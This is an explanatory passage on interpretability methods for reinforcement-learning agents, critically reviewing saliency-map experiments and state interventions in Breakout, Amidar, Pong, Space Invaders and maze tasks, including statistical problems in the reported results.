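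Tosch and colleagues had already tested whether the agent exploits tunnels. For each brick in the wall, they deleted the other five in its column, which left a tunnel blocked by one brick, and counted how many steps the agent took to hit that brick. An agent that exploits tunnels should open any of them quickly, but the median ranged from 17 to 400 steps depending on the brick. An agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million steps tended to send it to the centre column, whatever the wall looked like.

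These agents learned with a different algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), so the result doesn't transfer directly to the A2C agent. The experiment is still the better test of aiming because it measures where the ball goes. The result also fits the simpler explanation of a fixed habit.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player's character was almost always salient, as expected. The displayed score was often just as salient, which surprised the researchers. Amidar plays out the same way every time, so an agent could in principle use the score to track how far it is through a memorised route. Because the score was salient, Atrey and colleagues hypothesised that the agent had learned to use it as a guide to the board, which resulted in similar paths from game to game.

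They edited the score in four ways:

- **Intermittent reset:** set it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Random:** set it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- **Fixed:** choose a number from 0 to 200 and keep it for the whole game.
- **Decremented:** start at 3,000 and subtract 1 to 20 at every step.

Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of a game and recorded the reward and the saliency on the score. The accumulated reward differed from the unedited game under all four edits, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency on the score followed the unedited game closely. Because the maps stayed similar when the play changed, they concluded that saliency doesn't determine behaviour.

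They also calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for each edit. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

| Edit | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Jacobian maps |
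|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | r = 0.274, p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | r = −0.10, p = 0.002 | r = 0.149, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Random | r = 0.142, p = 7 × 10⁻⁶ | r = −0.02, p = 0.49 | r = 0.281, p = 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Fixed | r = 0.041, p = 0.20 | r = −0.02, p = 0.44 | r = 0.286, p = 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Decremented | r = 0.119, p = 0.00015 | r = −0.09, p = 0.007 | r = 0.261, p = 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The reported p-values for the object-map correlations are far below 0.05 for three of the four interventions, and only the fixed score gives an insignificant result. The main text states the reverse, that these correlations are insignificant "for all but one intervention". All four Jacobian correlations are significant too.

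But the p-values are unreliable. They match what the standard formula gives for 1,000 independent observations, but these observations are consecutive steps of a game. Accumulated reward is a running total, so its value at one step is nearly the same as at the step before, and the amount of independent information is much smaller. A correlation of 0.274 needs about 52 independent observations to be significant, and one of 0.119 needs about 270. The published figures don't show which correlations would still be significant after correcting for this dependence.

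The size of the correlations is more informative. With the largest correlation, 0.286, changes in saliency account for about 8% of the variation in reward changes, so it is fair to call the correlations weak, but not to call them insignificant.

A rule for handling deaths may also have created some of the correlation. When an agent died before step 1,000, Atrey and colleagues carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unedited game has 600 points and a saliency of 4 on the score at step 800, while an edited game ended at step 400 with 300 points. At step 800, the edited game is recorded as 300 points lower in reward and 4 lower in saliency. Both differences are negative because the agent is dead, even if its saliency was normal while it was playing. This would raise the correlations. It can't explain the slightly negative correlations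 for the perturbation maps, but it makes the positive ones hard to interpret. Comparing the games only while both agents were alive would remove the problem.

### Did the edit change the reward as well?

The experiment uses reward to summarise behaviour, so it matters how the program calculated the reward. Tosch and colleagues, who built Toybox as a drop-in replacement for the original games, say that Atari training programs typically calculate reward from changes in the score: +1 if it rises, −1 if it falls and 0 if it stays the same. If the reward came from the edited score, lowering that score to 0 would give a reward of −1, and holding it constant would give no reward however well the agent played. Atrey and colleagues don't say whether their edits affected the reward in this way.

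The deaths are better evidence. An agent that has stopped learning doesn't respond to the reward, so recording the reward incorrectly can't make the agent die sooner. If editing the score led to early deaths, the agent must have been choosing different actions, and the displayed digits are the obvious reason. The most useful positive finding of the three experiments is that a part of the screen that a human player could ignore affects how this agent plays.

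The saliency maps highlighted the score, and changing the score changed the agent's play, so the maps correctly identified something that affects play. They didn't show how the play would change, because saliency measures only how strongly the output depends on a region. A network can depend equally strongly on a 7 and a 3 while choosing different actions for each.

It is less certain whether the agent uses the score as a clock. If it did, it should struggle under all four edits, since each gives it the wrong number. Atrey and colleagues single out two edits as degrading performance, the resets and the random numbers, neither of which follows a steady order. Those edits also make the digits jump within the agent's frame stack, and the jumps may have disturbed the agent more than the wrong numbers did. The hypothesis predicts similar paths, and Toybox stores the player's position at every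 step, so comparing routes would be a better test than comparing rewards.

### Moving Amidar's enemies

Atrey and colleagues had the impression from the maps that enemies were more salient when close to the player. The corresponding hypothesis is that the agent avoids collisions because it has learned to identify nearby enemies.

They first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play. For each of the five enemies, they compared its saliency with its distance from the player, measured as the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. Then they took the enemies that were salient at each step, moved them closer and farther away, and measured the saliency again. A negative slope means that saliency falls as distance grows, as the hypothesis predicts. These are the results for the object maps:

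| Enemy | Observed slope | Observed r | Observed p | Slope after edits | r after edits | p after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.00016 | −0.008 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.008 | −0.275 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −0.011 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.033 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

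Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation in the observed data, which is roughly true of enemies 1 and 5. But enemy 4 has a clear correlation in the predicted direction, and enemy 3 has a weaker one in the opposite direction. The entry for enemy 2 must contain an error, because a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames can't have a p-value of 0.35. A correlation of about −0.03 would fit, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

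The perturbation maps, which appear only in the appendix, support the original impression much better:

| Enemy | Observed slope | Observed r | Observed p | Slope after edits | r after edits | p after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.052 | −0.204 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −0.374 | −0.126 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.043 | −0.191 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.536 | 0.132 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.065 | −0.283 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ | −0.039 | −0.008 | 0.92 |
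| 4 | −0.103 | −0.320 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | −0.005 | 0.003 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −0.062 | −0.217 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | −0.083 | 0.032 | 0.71 |

All five enemies were more salient when they were closer. The p-values are again unreliable because neighbouring frames are alike, but five correlations in the same direction are hard to dismiss as a misperception.

These patterns could still have an uninteresting cause. The player's character is almost always salient, and the blur used for perturbation maps spreads over several pixels. When an enemy comes close, its rectangle may therefore include some of the player's saliency. Object maps cover one object at a time, so they should be less affected, which may be why they show no consistent pattern.

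After the edits, most of the correlations are close to zero, but the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish no effect of distance on saliency from the effect seen in ordinary play. In the object maps, the slope for enemy 4 was −0.008 before the edits and −0.011 after them, so the estimated effect didn't shrink, but it became less certain. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.035 for the second slope, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.06. That range includes both zero and the slope from ordinary play. The same is true of every other enemy in the object maps and of enemies 2 to 5 in the perturbation maps.

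Enemy 1 in the perturbation maps is the exception. Its slope after the edits is about seven times as steep as before and significant at p = 0.01. It had the largest sample because it was salient more often than the others. Ten independent regressions would produce at least one such result by chance about 10% of the time, so this result justifies repeating the experiment with more data but doesn't establish an effect by itself.

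Some of the entries are impossible as printed. A slope and its correlation must have the same sign, but for enemies 4 and 5 the perturbation maps have a negative slope and a positive correlation after the edits. For the Jacobian maps, the observed slopes are all negative, and four of the five are significant, with correlations between −0.076 and −0.145. After the edits, Atrey and colleagues report 0 for every slope, correlation and p-value, which they take to suggest that distance has no impact on Jacobian saliency. But a flat line would have a p-value near 1, so the zeros look more like the result of a calculation on data with no variation.

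The choice of enemies may also have weakened the result. The researchers moved only enemies that were already salient, which left out many low-saliency cases, and a relationship is harder to detect when part of the range is missing.

As in Breakout, the experiment did not measure the behaviour named in the hypothesis. Tosch and colleagues came closer to measuring it by changing how the enemies move and starting them near the player. Their A2C agent did surprisingly well at first, but they noticed that it was using its jumps, which let the player pass enemies, at the beginning of the game. With jumps disabled, the player died quickly under every movement rule except the fixed paths from training. They took this as a sign that agents may have memorised the enemies' usual routes without learning to avoid enemies in general.

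### Which assumption failed?

The prediction that saliency will stay similar depends on the hypothesis and three assumptions: that the edit preserves the concept and everything else that matters, that the network should treat the original and edited scenes alike, and that saliency tracks what the network has learned. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone.

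Sliding or mirroring the bricks leaves a tunnel intact but changes the shot needed to reach it, so it would be surprising if the saliency map of an agent that aims at tunnels stayed the same.

Mirroring the whole scene avoids that problem but relies more on the assumption of symmetry. Atrey and colleagues write that learned policies "should be semantically invariant" under such changes. A good player's policy would be, but training doesn't enforce this. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting a pattern shifts the response. Mirroring a pattern doesn't generally mirror the response, and the layer of 512 units that follows has a separate weight for each position. An agent that has dug nearly all its tunnels on one side may have learned to use tunnels only there. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they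 are, but not against the narrower claim that it aims at tunnels on the left.

Research on image classifiers has raised doubts about saliency maps themselves. Julius Adebayo and colleagues argued that some popular methods are unsuitable for explanation because their maps are not sensitive to the model they are supposed to explain. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) re-examine that argument in causal terms and point out that there is no ground truth for what a correct map should look like. If a map mostly traces the edges in an image, it will change when the bricks move, whatever the network has learned about tunnels.

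A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a researcher gives the tunnel hypothesis a 50% chance of being true and each of the three assumptions an 80% chance, all independent. If all four are true, the saliency will match. If any is false, it will match by chance 20% of the time. A failure to match then lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 33%, too small a drop to refute it. If the researcher had first raised the probability of each assumption to 95%, the same failure would lower the probability of the hypothesis to 12%.

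Researchers can check the assumptions separately. They can use matched control states to see whether an edit disturbed something else, and training records to see whether the agent ever encountered tunnels on the other side. They can also use an agent with a planted cue, like the hint pixels used by Greydanus and colleagues, to test whether a type of map responds to something the network is known to use.

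A successful prediction would have been ambiguous too, because saliency would follow the gap across the screen even if the network reacted to any dark vertical stripe.

### Comparing attention with behaviour

More recent work addresses the easier question of whether changing the objects that a map highlights affects play more than changing the objects it doesn't. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures an agent's "attention" to an object as the object's share of the total saliency. Its main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's output without editing the image. At each layer, it divides the output among the units that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels. The study adds up the relevance of the pixels in each object and averages the result over 50 frames.

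The researchers trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards. Early in training, all four groups shifted attention from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

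Then the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward over ten games:

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

An agent whose score falls from its usual 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. During training, Δr approached −1, or almost complete failure, for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, and found no measurable effect on any algorithm.

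This is stronger support for saliency than anything in Atrey and colleagues' survey of claims, because differences between the agents' maps matched differences in their behaviour. The control also rules out the possibility that DQN agents fail whenever that many pixels change. However, the new colours changed how the bricks were rendered and left them in place, so the test shows that some agents depend on how bricks look, but not whether they recognise a tunnel.

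The type of algorithm is also a confounder. The two algorithms with high attention to bricks both learn by estimating the value of each action, while A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly. Something else about value-based learning could make an agent fragile when the bricks change colour. Comparing individual DQN agents could separate this effect from that of attention, because the study tracked both attention and robustness throughout training.

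The harmless score edit in Breakout doesn't contradict the harmful one in Amidar. The games and agents are different, and the Breakout edit changed only the score's colour, so the digits were still correct.

Another experiment used a custom version of Pong with two balls. Agents earned a reward only for returning the first ball in one variant, and for returning either ball in the other. The researchers put 20 agents from each variant through 100 staged trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball that received more of their attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference.

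The reward could account for most of that agreement, since it shapes both what an agent's network responds to and which ball the agent learns to hit. The variant in which the second ball was worthless is more telling. Its agents still gave that ball some attention, and in the trials they still sometimes played it. Someone might have predicted this from the maps, but not from the reward alone.

The study's third setting is a simulated arm that presses one of four buttons according to the colour on a screen. When the buttons never moved, agents relied heavily on proprioception, the sense of where the arm is, and gave the buttons little visual attention. The researchers suspected that the agents had in effect memorised the positions. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. These agents gave the buttons significantly more attention (p = 0.009) but performed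 far worse, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4. The comparison shows that the training environment changes what agents attend to. Testing whether the original agents had memorised the positions would require moving the buttons in front of them and seeing where the arm goes.

Even a saliency map that correctly identifies every object an agent uses may not reveal the agent's strategy. Maps for Pong agents trained with PPO highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) objects that such maps "do not explain the core reasoning". The enemy paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent could be tracking either one, and the map would highlight both.

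## Can a state change show which cue the agent follows?

In ordinary Pong, an agent that tracks the ball and an agent that tracks the opponent's paddle move their paddles to nearly the same place. To tell the agents apart, a researcher has to make the two cues imply different paddle positions. The clearest demonstration uses a small maze, where researchers controlled what each agent could learn.

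### A pill and a floor

An agent chooses between the left and right arms of a T-shaped maze, one of which ends in a reward pill. The run finishes when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is either grass or sand. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only on mazes where one floor type always went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor type and pill location.

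Each test run used one of the two mazes from agent A's training, with the pill randomly either left in place or moved to the other arm. A second experiment randomised the floor instead. The table shows the probabilities estimated from 1,000 runs.

| Situation | Choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill seen on the left | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill seen on the right | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
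| do(pill on the left) | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| do(pill on the right) | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| do(grass floor) | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| do(sand floor) | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Both agents appear to seek the pill in the first two rows, but they differ in the next two. Agent A goes left 53.6% of the time when the researchers put the pill on the left, and 52.7% (1 − 0.473) when they put it on the right. Moving the pill changes how often it goes left by about one percentage point, compared with 99 points for agent B. Changing the floor has an effect of 98 points on agent A and about one point on agent B.

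The table's floor rows seem to conflict with the training. According to the description of the set-up, agent A learned in mazes with sand and a pill on the left, or grass and a pill on the right, so it should go left on sand. In the table, it goes left on grass. An agent that did the reverse of what its training rewarded would have failed in ordinary mazes, where agent A succeeded about 99% of the time. Most likely, someone swapped the labels. The next experiment pairs grass with left and sand with right, as the table does. The floor determines agent A's direction under both labellings, so the conclusion is the same.

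The two interventions also test different things. Moving the pill shows that agent A doesn't follow the pill, but not what the agent follows instead. The researchers had to think of the floor as a possible cue before they could test it. They point out that the floor was easy to spot in this maze and that the real cue may be much harder to find elsewhere.

### Why more observation would not help

Déletang and colleagues calculated the effect of moving the pill with the adjustment formula, the same tool that reversed the verdict on the drug in the earlier example with 700 patients. For a pill on the left, it is

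P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | pill left, floor) × P(floor)

where the sum runs over the two kinds of floor. The ordinary conditional probability has almost the same form:

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | pill left, floor) × P(floor | pill left)

Only the weights differ. When someone merely observes agent A's kind of maze, a pill on the left always comes with its usual floor, so that floor has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0. The result is 0.996. In the adjustment formula, each floor keeps its overall frequency of about one half:

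P(left | do(pill left)) = 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × (the probability of going left when the pill is on the left and the floor is the wrong one)

The researcher can't estimate the last probability from observation, because the wrong floor never occurs with a pill on the left. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the observations are compatible with any answer between 0.498 and 0.998. Agent A is close to the bottom of that range and agent B is close to the top. More runs of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. The formula worked in the drug example because both groups of patients included people who took the drug and people who didn't.

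Software may hide the gap by filling in an estimate for the missing combination. Déletang and colleagues estimated their probabilities with a flat prior, which in effect adds one imaginary run for each possible outcome. An agent that succeeds in all of 250 runs gets an estimate of 251/252, or 0.996, so agent B may never have failed. For a combination with no runs, the estimate is 1/2. A researcher who applied the formula to observations alone would get 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.748 for both agents. This figure looks like a measurement, but part of it comes from the prior. To avoid this, Déletang and colleagues ran the agents from the altered mazes and estimated those probabilities separately.

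Even a few natural exceptions would have helped show which cue the agent follows. If 1% of ordinary mazes had the wrong floor, 1,000 runs would include about ten of them. An agent that follows the floor would go to the wrong end in nearly all ten, while one that follows the pill would do so in almost none.

### Memory inside the agent or beside it

An agent can also create a cue through its own actions. In the floor-memory maze described earlier, the agent without memory used the nearest wall as a reminder of the tile it had seen. Before any intervention, it reached the correct end 99.0% of the time for one cue and 97.7% for the other, compared with 99.6% for the agent with memory. Both agents usually walked along the wall on the side of the reward, so their routes did not show how they differed.

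Pushing the agent to the opposite wall could distinguish the possible explanations because they predict different results. An agent that remembers the tile should cross back and find the reward. An agent that relies on the wall should carry on to the wrong end. If the push merely confuses the agent, it should sometimes end up on each side, perhaps about equally often.

The agent with memory still succeeded. The other agent reached the correct end with probability 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other. Both are far below one half, which counts against confusion. The agent was still navigating reliably, but by a cue that now pointed the wrong way. This doesn't fully explain the 0.107, which means that the agent still reached the correct end in about one run in ten. These agents sample their actions from learned probabilities, which could account for some of those runs.

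The second agent's network had no memory layer, so it couldn't have remembered the tile. The experiment therefore tested the method on a case with a known answer. The same push would be more informative for an agent that has a memory but may not be using it.

### Four tests in Toybox

Atari games rarely have two cues as distinct as a pill and a floor. Tosch and colleagues used Toybox to test what trained agents respond to in Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. They presented the tests as demonstrations of the software, and some of the results are more informative than others.

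A Breakout agent might follow the ball, or it might have memorised paddle movements for the few launch angles it saw in training. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart. An agent that follows the ball should cope with all of them, but one that relies on memorised movements should fail at unfamiliar angles.

The agent coped with most launch angles, although its scores varied a lot. It scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but this is weak evidence about the agent, because Toybox's Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced between the side walls forever. With some vertical launches, the agent kept the ball bouncing straight up and down off the middle of the paddle and made no progress. A good player would not do that, but the agent did keep the paddle under the ball. The test therefore suggests that the agent was tracking the ball rather than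 repeating memorised movements, at least for the first return. After that, the ball may have been back on a familiar course.

In the almost complete tunnel test described earlier, a single brick blocks each tunnel. If the agent aims at tunnels, the time it takes to remove that brick should be roughly symmetrical between the left and right sides of the wall. Instead, the agent cleared one central column very quickly. The column just left of that one and some bricks in the upper left took somewhat longer, and the others were all about equally slow.

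A fixed habit of hitting the ball to favourite places fits better, because the time would then depend on where the brick is. However, an agent that aimed for tunnels only near the centre would also produce a lopsided pattern, so a lack of symmetry does not rule out tunnelling. To test for this, a researcher could scatter the five missing bricks over other columns and time the agent again. If it hit the central brick just as quickly, the gap around the brick would have made no difference. The test also does not show what the agent does with a finished tunnel, because an agent could use an open gap without recognising one that still has a brick in it.

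Tosch and colleagues tested whether the Amidar agent watches the enemies or has memorised their routes. In addition to the fixed, random and chasing movement rules described earlier, they tried a diagonal pattern in which enemies reverse direction at the edges of the board. They combined each of the four rules with a normal start or a start close to the player, and with jumps allowed or disabled.

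An agent that watches the enemies should avoid them under any rule, while one that has memorised their routes should do well only when they keep to those routes. From the normal start, the agent made progress under all four rules, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because the enemies start far away and take time to arrive. The close start without jumps was more revealing, as the player avoided an early death there only when the enemies followed their fixed routes.

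Memorised routes would explain this, but so would difficulty, because five enemies that start beside the player and give chase could defeat even an agent that watches them closely. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the early deaths when enemies move randomly, since they don't seek out the player, though a crowded start is dangerous under any movement rule. A sharper test would move one enemy further along its own route, as Witty and colleagues did, so that its visible position no longer matched the memorised timetable. An agent following the timetable would try to avoid the enemy at its scheduled position and run into it at its actual position.

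In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two of them, leaving a different one each time, and recorded how long the player spent at each horizontal position. For comparison, they also ran the game with all three shields and with none. An agent that uses shields for cover should spend more time under the remaining one, but the player's preferred positions didn't appear to change in any condition.

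This suggests that the agent's position doesn't depend on the shields. The agent may never have learned that shields protect it, or it may have had little need for protection. Tosch and colleagues describe their version of the game as fairly uninteresting, since even random actions can score quite well. However, totals over a whole game could hide brief responses, such as moving under a shield only when a shot is close.

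At least one other agent does depend on where the shields are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut a DQN agent's typical score from 4,173 to 475. A PPO agent's score fell from 1,406 to 1,158, a drop small enough to be chance. The DQN agent's lower score doesn't show whether it was using the shields for cover, to find its own position, or for something else.

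### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the opponent in Pong follows the ball. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball, sampled every tenth frame.

The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are so closely correlated (0.996) that an agent could ignore the ball, copy the opponent, and usually have its paddle in the right place. If the ball's height varies evenly over a range of 156 pixels, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Predicting the ball's height from the opponent's paddle then leaves a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.996²), or about 4 pixels, while the agent's own paddle is 16 pixels high.

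Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem through an agent built to be readable. Its input is a list of objects and their positions. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, and a small network learns to choose actions from these. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In one Pong frame, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable cue than the ball because the ball flickers.

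A readable tree is evidence only about its own agent, so the researchers also tested whether ordinary image-based agents had learned the same shortcut. They changed the renderer to hide the opponent's paddle while the opponent continued to play. In the normal game, the image-based PPO agent scored 16.4 on a scale from −21 to 21, and the readable agent scored 17.2. With the opponent hidden, both fell to the level of random play, which scores −20.7. DQN agents showed similar drops.

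Another possible explanation for the collapse is that Pong is too hard for a player who can't see the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues tested this by deleting the opponent from the readable agent's list of objects and training it again. The new agent scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play with the opponent hidden. It won by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

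The other explanation is that an image with only one paddle is unlike anything in training, so the network might fail even if it normally tracks the ball. The hidden-opponent test can't exclude this. A frozen opponent is a better test because both paddles and the ball stay on the screen. In HackAtari's LazyEnemy version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 80 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 140. In the normal game, the opponent would be near 140 by then, so following either cue would put the agent's paddle in about the same place. In the altered game, the opponent is still at 80, so an agent that copies it will miss the ball by about 60 pixels.

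These are typical scores from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. For the agents, each figure is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Player | Normal opponent | Frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51, a variant of DQN | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA, a method for training on many machines at once | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, with everything but the objects masked out | 18 | 12 |
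| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

After the change, DQN and PPO agents went from winning easily to losing by roughly 21 points to 6. The game was still playable, since the IMPALA agent and the agent with masked images won without any retraining. The human scores also support this, but only weakly, because there were about eight players per game, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and everyone played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice.

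Reliance on the opponent's paddle is common among these agents, but the two that kept winning show that Pong doesn't require it, even when the paddle is visible. IMPALA's drop from 9 to 6 is within the margin of error. In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and found that it mastered the game without relying on the opponent.

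The affected agents don't seem to only copy the opponent, either. At −15, they still win about six points a game, while a random player wins almost none. They may combine both cues, or the frozen opponent may leave them some easy points. Scores can't distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher could record the height of the agent's paddle as each ball arrives and compare it with the heights of the ball and the frozen opponent. In the example, a paddle near 80 would mean that the agent was copying the opponent, one near 140 would mean that it was tracking the ball, and one in between would suggest a mixture.

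### What makes a cue test strong

Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues measures how much a single trial can reveal. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing at random, and the other copies it but takes a random step 10% of the time. An observer can't tell which agent leads just by watching, because the record looks the same either way.

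The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. Blue would be equally likely to go either way if it were the leader, but would almost always go left if it were the copier. A blue step to the right therefore raised the probability that blue leads from 50% to 82%. A step to the left lowered it only to 36%, because a leader would also have gone left half the time.

By Bayes' rule, an observed action multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. This ratio is largest when each hypothesis strongly predicts an action that the other rules out. Suppose that in the maze with the wrong floor, a pill-follower goes to the pill 99% of the time and a floor-follower does so 1% of the time. A single run then shifts the odds by a factor of 99, enough to take a researcher from 50% to 99% confidence. In the shield test, an agent that doesn't understand shields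 and an agent that doesn't need them would both stay where they were, so the ratio is 1 and repeating the test would not distinguish them.

A strong test needs two cues that agreed throughout training, a state change that makes them conflict, and rival hypotheses that predict different actions. It helps if following the wrong cue leads to recognisable, competent behaviour, because that shows the change didn't simply break the agent. Delfosse and colleagues cite an example from the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, agents avoided it and headed for the end of the level.

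The researcher should also record the agent's actions, because agents that follow different cues can have similar success rates. In another maze that Déletang and colleagues built, a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent needs a key to open it. One agent had trained with open and closed doors, and the other only with closed ones. Both collected the reward in at least 97% of runs. When the researchers set the door to open, the first agent picked up the key 51% of the time and the second 99.6% of the time. The second agent was ignoring whether the door was open.

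## Does failure in a changed state show that a concept is missing?

The floor-following agent's mistake in the maze was easy to interpret because the agent still walked competently to the end of a corridor. After most state changes, the researcher sees only a lower score. If a researcher moves an enemy next to the player in Amidar and the agent soon dies, the agent may have learned nothing about nearby enemies. It may instead avoid them in ordinary games but respond erratically to a board unlike any it has seen. Or the enemy may be so close that no player could escape. To show that the concept is missing, the researcher has to rule out unfamiliarity and difficulty as explanations.

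### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues made the idea of an unfamiliar state more precise. They sorted a game's valid states by how an agent could get to them:

- On-policy states are those the trained agent reaches, with more than some tiny probability, when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
- Off-policy states are those this agent doesn't reach but some other policy would.
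- Unreachable states are those the game could continue from, although no policy leads to them from the normal start.

In Amidar, a board on which someone has covered 20 segments in an unusual order is off-policy. A board with one segment covered before the player has moved is unreachable, because the player has to cross a segment to cover it. Random pixels belong to none of the three groups, since they don't correspond to any game state. Rule changes also fall outside these groups, and Witty and colleagues treat them as a separate problem, transfer learning.

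States are sorted by the finished agent's policy, not by its training history. An agent makes many random moves while it learns, so it may have visited an off-policy state and memorised what to do there, but it can't have visited an unreachable one. Good play in an unreachable state is therefore strong evidence of a general skill, while bad play there is hard to interpret because the state is new to the agent.

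Witty and colleagues used two measures. Total accumulated reward is what the agent earns from the altered state onwards. Value estimate error compares the network's prediction, v̂(s), with the reward that the agent goes on to collect on average, v_π(s):

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

If the network predicts 50 points and the agent earns 5, the error is 45. A network that recognised a hopeless state would predict about 5, with an error near 0. A low reward with a small error therefore suggests that the state is hard. A large error shows that the network misjudged the state, whether or not the state was hard.

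### One covered segment in Amidar

The main agent in these experiments was a DQN with several later refinements, trained for about 50 million actions. To create off-policy states, Witty and colleagues let the agent take over partway through games that people or other agents had begun, or made it take 10 or 20 random moves. To create unreachable states, they changed the game before it started by covering one to four segments, adding a segment, moving the player, shifting one enemy along its path, or removing one to four enemies.

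In one example, covering a single segment cut the agent's reward about tenfold. When segments were already covered or the player started somewhere new, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without crossing a single segment. The network consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, and the overestimates were largest where the agent played worst. In unaltered games, its errors were small, and overestimates and underestimates were about equally common.

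Difficulty can't explain the covered-segment result, because starting with a segment already covered leaves the player at least as close to finishing the level. The agent had met covered segments in every training game, so only the combination of a covered segment and a fresh start was new. The result is good evidence that the agent had no general skill of heading for uncovered track, but the network may still distinguish covered from uncovered track on its usual route.

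Training from more varied positions helped. An agent that began each training game with 50 random actions scored almost twice as much as the main agent, both from the human starting points and after all five changes. Random actions could not have produced an unreachable state, so the agent had learned something that carried over to states it could not have seen in training. Longer training made agents slightly worse in altered states, while halving the size of the fully connected layers made them better.

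To find out how much reward was available after each change, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each altered version of the game. These are its earnings as a share of the baseline reward:

| Change | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Add a segment | 94% |
| Move the player | 90% |
| Cover one to four segments | 77% |
| Shift one enemy | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

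The first four figures show that a player could still earn most of the reward. Amidar can't be harder with fewer enemies, because the enemies follow fixed paths and a route that avoids all five also avoids any four of them. The benchmark agent behind the last figure must therefore have learned badly, perhaps through one unlucky training run. A benchmark agent's score is a lower bound on what a player could earn, so a high score rules out difficulty as an explanation, but a low score doesn't show that the game is harder.

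### Changes that make the game easier for people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* uses human performance to control for difficulty. It tests agents on game changes that should leave human scores the same or raise them. If people do no worse after a change but an agent's score collapses, the cause is unlikely to be that the game became harder.

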